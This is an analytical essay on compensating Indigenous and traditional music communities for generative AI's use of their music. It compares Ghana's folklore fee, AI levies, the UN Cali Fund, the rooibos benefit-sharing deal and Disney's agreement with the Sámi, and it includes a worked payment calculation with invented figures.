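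Limelight's *AI and our music industry* bases these percentages on only 38 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander musicians and 53 Māori musicians, so the much-quoted 89 per cent is about 34 people. Even if the 38 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, and members who worry about AI were probably more likely to answer. The survey still makes it hard to believe that most First Nations musicians are relaxed about AI, but it can't support fine comparisons between the groups. The 81 per cent that APRA AMCOS reports for Māori respondents combines those who disagreed that AI would bring opportunities for Māori music with those who didn't know, so it doesn't show how many disagreed.

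The 83 per cent is the most useful result for anyone designing a payment scheme because it concerns who gets to act. A cheque from a central pool would not meet that demand. Michelle Levings, who records as GLVES, described another problem to APRA AMCOS. Someone who wants a cheap "First Nations sound" for atmosphere can generate one in which no one has any rights and for which no culture gets credit.

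### Why tracing single works can leave a tradition with nothing

Levings's example is hard for a licence that pays by tracing. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose that an output should infringe a work if the model couldn't have produced it without that work in its training set. If *g*(C) stands for everything a generator can make after training on a collection C, then:

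*outputs that depend on work c = g(C) − g(C without c)*

Under certain assumptions, the share of outputs that depend on any single work provably shrinks toward zero as the collection grows. This happens when very unusual new works are extremely rare, because the model can then produce the same output in many ways. If radically different works continue to appear, some outputs can keep depending on one of them indefinitely.

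Liang and Lu are writing about infringement, but the result also creates a problem for payment. Suppose a model has trained on 400 recordings of one people's wedding songs. It couldn't imitate the style at all if all 400 were removed, but it could still learn the style from any 399 of them. If payment depended on a test that removes one work at a time, none of the singers would be paid. This problem is especially serious for traditions because they consist largely of people singing much the same songs in much the same way. It would be fairer to treat the tradition as one contributor and pay it collectively.

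### Fees for public-domain works, and "Yaa Amponsah"

Some countries charge for commercial use of works that are no longer under copyright, an arrangement known as the paying public domain. Argentina introduced such a fee in 1958 to help finance its national arts fund. Under WIPO and UNESCO's 1976 model law, users would pay a percentage of their receipts from such works and from national folklore, and some of the money would go to protecting folklore. Users owe the fee regardless of who created the work, so nobody has to find an author.

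Ghana's folklore fee is the best-known example for traditional music. Paul Simon's "Spirit Voices", from his 1990 album *The Rhythm of the Saints*, uses a melody from "Yaa Amponsah", a Ghanaian song first recorded in 1928. Graphic Online's *Folklore, the dollar spinner we didn’t know* reports that Simon contacted the copyright office in Accra about the song's origins and made a first payment of US$16,000. The song had since brought the government more than US$80,000 over 19 years, about US$4,200 a year. Graphic Online attributes the modest total to the law then in force, which covered only works sold in Ghana or imported there.

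Simon had credited the melody to the musician Jacob Sam and his band, the Kumasi Trio. According to The Conversation's *Ghana’s copyright law for folklore hampers cultural growth*, the government investigated and asserted that the melody was folklore and therefore belonged to the state. If officials had accepted Simon's attribution, Sam's family might have had a claim. The episode helped shape Ghana's 2005 copyright act, which makes Ghanaians as well as foreigners pay to use folklore. The government argued that, under the principle of national treatment, it could charge foreigners only if it charged its own people too, according to *Copyright and folklore in Ghana*. The same article notes that the act doesn't set the fee in advance.

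Other payments have been smaller or local. Graphic Online reported that the Japanese company JVC paid about US$2,000 for a film on African music and dance, and that Vodafone and the Ghana Stock Exchange paid royalties for the adinkra symbols in their logos. It also found that the makers of *Black Panther* had paid nothing for the film's kente cloth.

Ghana's National Folklore Board has since begun demanding licences for online uses of folklore. Information Services Department's *Folklore Board Demands Authorisation and Royalties for Use of Ghanaian Cultural Content* says that anyone who streams a festival or puts folklore in a video needs a licence, even if they make no direct profit, and that the law applies to content made abroad. YFM Ghana reports that personal use and use in a customary setting are free. On the board's reading, a company that sells AI-generated adinkra prints would surely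 owe a fee, and one that trains a music generator on Ewe drumming might. No AI developer seems to have paid one, and a company in California would probably not pay until a court whose authority it accepts ordered it to.

The fee has also discouraged the people it should help. Stephen Collins (2015) argues in *The Commoditisation of Culture* that the law treats folklore as a symbol of national identity that the state can own, and obscures its role as a source of new work. Foreign scrapers ignore the permission requirement that Ghanaian playwrights have to follow. If Ghana wants revenue from AI, it would do better to publish a tariff for commercial training and let its own artists use folklore for free, as far as its treaty obligations allow.

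### A levy on developers

Many countries already use levies to collect payment for uses that nobody can count. West Germany began charging for recording equipment in 1965 because no collecting society could monitor home taping. Collecting societies then divide the money by proxies such as airplay and sales, which would leave traditional music out again. But a law can reserve part of a levy for common purposes. France requires a quarter of its private copying levy to support new work, live performance, training and similar activities.

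In 2023, the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben proposed that providers of generative AI systems pay a levy on their systems' output, with the money going to the social and cultural funds of collecting societies. Lawmakers could reserve a share of such a levy for tradition-holders. Some versions of the draft WIPO agreement would also have users of traditions share their gains, but not through a levy.

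South Africa has shown that an industry-wide payment can work. Under an agreement signed in 2019, the rooibos tea industry pays Khoi and San organisations 1.5 per cent of the price that farmers receive, in recognition of their ancestors' knowledge of the plant. The first annual payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand, or roughly US$700,000. Nobody had to trace a packet of tea to a particular family's knowledge. It helped that a biodiversity law required benefit-sharing, that nearly all rooibos passes through a few processors, and that the Khoi and San already had councils that could sign. AI developers are also few and large, but they draw on an enormous number of traditions.

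### The Cali Fund

The closest international precedent is the Cali Fund, launched in February 2025 under the UN biodiversity convention. It concerns digital sequence information, which is data on the genetic make-up of plants, animals and microbes that anyone can download from public databases. Governments set up the fund because a company can develop a drug from this data without visiting the country where the plant grows. A developer can likewise train a model on a song without visiting the village it comes from.

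The Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026) says that companies in sectors that benefit from the data should pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue if they exceed at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: US$20 million in assets, US$50 million in sales and US$5 million in profit. At least half of the money is for needs that Indigenous Peoples and local communities identify themselves. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) calculates that Moderna would have owed US$30 million on US$30 billion of Covid vaccine sales.

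The UN biodiversity fund's designers mentioned a possible US$1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026, it had received US$7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026): US$5,000 from Prozomix, US$1,085 from E-BIOM and US$1,000 from TierraViva AI. Communities worldwide would share half, or about US$3,500.

Companies are told only that they "should" contribute, so payment is voluntary. No country had a law encouraging them to pay, and a company has little reason to contribute if its competitors don't. Firms also told campaigners that they wanted safeguards on how the money would be spent and assurance that no government would charge them again for the same data. The drug industry's federation says the design overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use the data. A voluntary levy on AI developers would face the same complaints.

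At a summit in Yerevan in October 2026, governments discussed how to fix the scheme under which companies pay for using genetic sequence data. COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* gave ministers two options. Companies should pay on their total revenue, or they could choose to pay only on revenue from products that use the data. The same choice would determine how much an AI levy raises. If a company has US$100 billion in sales, including US$100 million from a music generator, a 0.1 per cent levy would raise US$100 million on total revenue and US$100,000 on the music generator's revenue alone.

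The president's draft decision kept the two rates and called for further study of the product-based option. It would let the fund make early payments only once it held US$150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected (the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*). Communities in developing countries and countries with economies in transition would receive 90 per cent of the communities' half, and those in developed countries, such as Māori and Sámi, would receive 10 per cent. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts at the summit, but describes the fund as nearly empty.

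The proposed formula divides most of the money among countries by an index of their biodiversity. That part wouldn't transfer to culture, because no one has a comparable index for songs and governments seem unlikely to agree on whose music is the most diverse.

### Disney and the Sámi

A community can also negotiate directly with one company instead of using the pools. Disney's *Frozen 2* draws on the culture of the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and north-western Russia. In 2019, before the film's release, Disney signed an agreement with the Sámi parliaments of Norway, Sweden and Finland and the Saami Council, a non-governmental organisation. A group of Sámi experts advised the filmmakers, and Disney agreed to make a North Sámi version and to offer learning opportunities for Sámi people who work in film.

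Disney didn't publish a licence fee, and the known benefits were mostly in kind. A Sámi-language film for children may be worth more to a small language than a modest royalty. The agreement was also made before the film's release, so the Sámi could influence how it portrayed them, which a levy would not have allowed.

The *Frozen 2* agreement was possible because Disney had a single expensive product and a reputation to protect, and the Sámi had elected parliaments that could sign. A flamenco guitarist in Jerez has neither advantage when facing a company whose generator imitates hundreds of genres. Unlike a single film, a model can also keep producing new material. Any film contract a community signs today should say whether the studio may train models on the recordings or sell the recordings to someone who will.

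### A payment calculation with invented figures

How much a tradition earns depends far more on how a scheme divides its money than on how much it collects. In a hypothetical example, a music developer earns $100 million a year.

If a developer with $100 million in revenue pays 10 per cent of it into a licence pool, the pool holds $10 million. Dividing the pool by hours of training material would give $5,000 to a community whose tradition supplied 0.05 per cent of the hours. Dividing it by what users ask for would give the same community $200,000 if 2 per cent of prompts named its tradition. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue, with half reserved for communities, would produce $50,000 for all communities together.

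The table shows what each community would receive after administration costs. The first two rows cover only the communities that share the one tradition, while the last row covers all the communities in the scheme.

| Method | Before costs | 10 communities, 15% costs | 10 communities, 40% costs | 100 communities, 40% costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training hours | $5,000 | $425 | $300 | $30 |
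| Share of prompts | $200,000 | $17,000 | $12,000 | $1,200 |
| Levy, half reserved | $50,000 | $4,250 | $3,000 | $300 |

Percentages understate the costs of making small payments, because much of the work is the same whatever the amount. Suppose it costs $500 per community to confirm who represents it, translate the papers and transfer the money. These costs would use up the $5,000 with ten communities, the $50,000 from the levy with 100, and the $200,000 of prompt money with 400.

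Paying communities according to how often prompts name them compensates them for imitation of their style, even if the developer learned that style from tourists' recordings. But this method favours well-known peoples. Users who want Aboriginal art rarely type "Ngunnawal", and a request for "tribal drums" names no community. A developer could also change the count by rewriting prompts before they reach the model. Paying by the hours of recordings in the training data covers only copying, and it favours peoples whose songs outsiders recorded heavily, often without asking.

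Under a collecting society's ordinary rules, the community's figure in the first two rows would be zero, because the songs are in the public domain. The money would go to whoever registered the arrangements, or stay in the pool for other members. For the community to receive any of the amounts shown, a scheme has to name tradition-holders as payees.

### States that keep the money, and payments that look like permission

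In Ghana, the payments for "Yaa Amponsah" went to the state, which supports the complaint that governments keep what they collect for communities. A finance ministry with a deficit is likely to spend the fees on other things. A law can make this harder by keeping the money out of the general budget and requiring public accounts. The Yerevan draft would also let the Cali Fund pay communities through institutions they choose, provided this fits national legislation. An unfriendly government could use that condition to insist on handling the money. Direct payment works only where a community has decided who receives money on its behalf.

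A more basic objection is that payment makes an unwanted use look acceptable. A family that believes outsiders shouldn't hear a funeral song doesn't want royalties from it, and a developer that has paid into a fund will probably cite the payment when someone complains. India's proposal would make this problem worse because it offers money instead of a right to refuse.

The best reply is to write the scheme so that paying doesn't give developers permission. A levy can work like a pollution charge, which a factory owes without gaining a right to pollute. Anthropic's book settlement released claims over the company's past conduct but not over what its models produce. A community fund could likewise pay for what developers have already taken while leaving every community free to refuse future use at any price. Communities should also be able to turn down the money without losing their right to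 complain. Even so, a levy would weaken the political case for stronger rights, because lawmakers could say they had dealt with the matter. Communities that care mostly about sacred material have good reason to oppose a levy unless it comes with a rule protecting that material.

A small levy would also raise very little per person. CISAC projects that generated music could bring in nearly US$17 billion a year by 2028. If it did, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise about US$17 million a year. Half of that, shared equally among the world's roughly 476 million Indigenous people, would come to less than two US cents each, before costs.

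A fund should not distribute the money that way. It can save the money for several years, so that a smaller share goes on the cost of making payments. In the invented example, ten communities paid by training hours would get nothing if the scheme spent $500 a year on the cost of paying each of them. If it paid them once every five years, it would have $25,000 and spend $5,000 on costs, so each would get $2,000. Or the fund could award grants for things that communities need anyway, such as digitising old tapes or paying a lawyer. US$8.5 million a year would cover 170 grants of US$50,000.

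Grants require staff to review applications, and they tend to go to communities with experienced grant writers. They also don't compensate people who lose work. A singer whose village gets a new archive may still be hired for fewer weddings. A higher rate would help more than a better formula. The same market would yield about US$5 billion a year at GEMA's 30 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and even 1 per cent of that for traditional music would be US$51 million.
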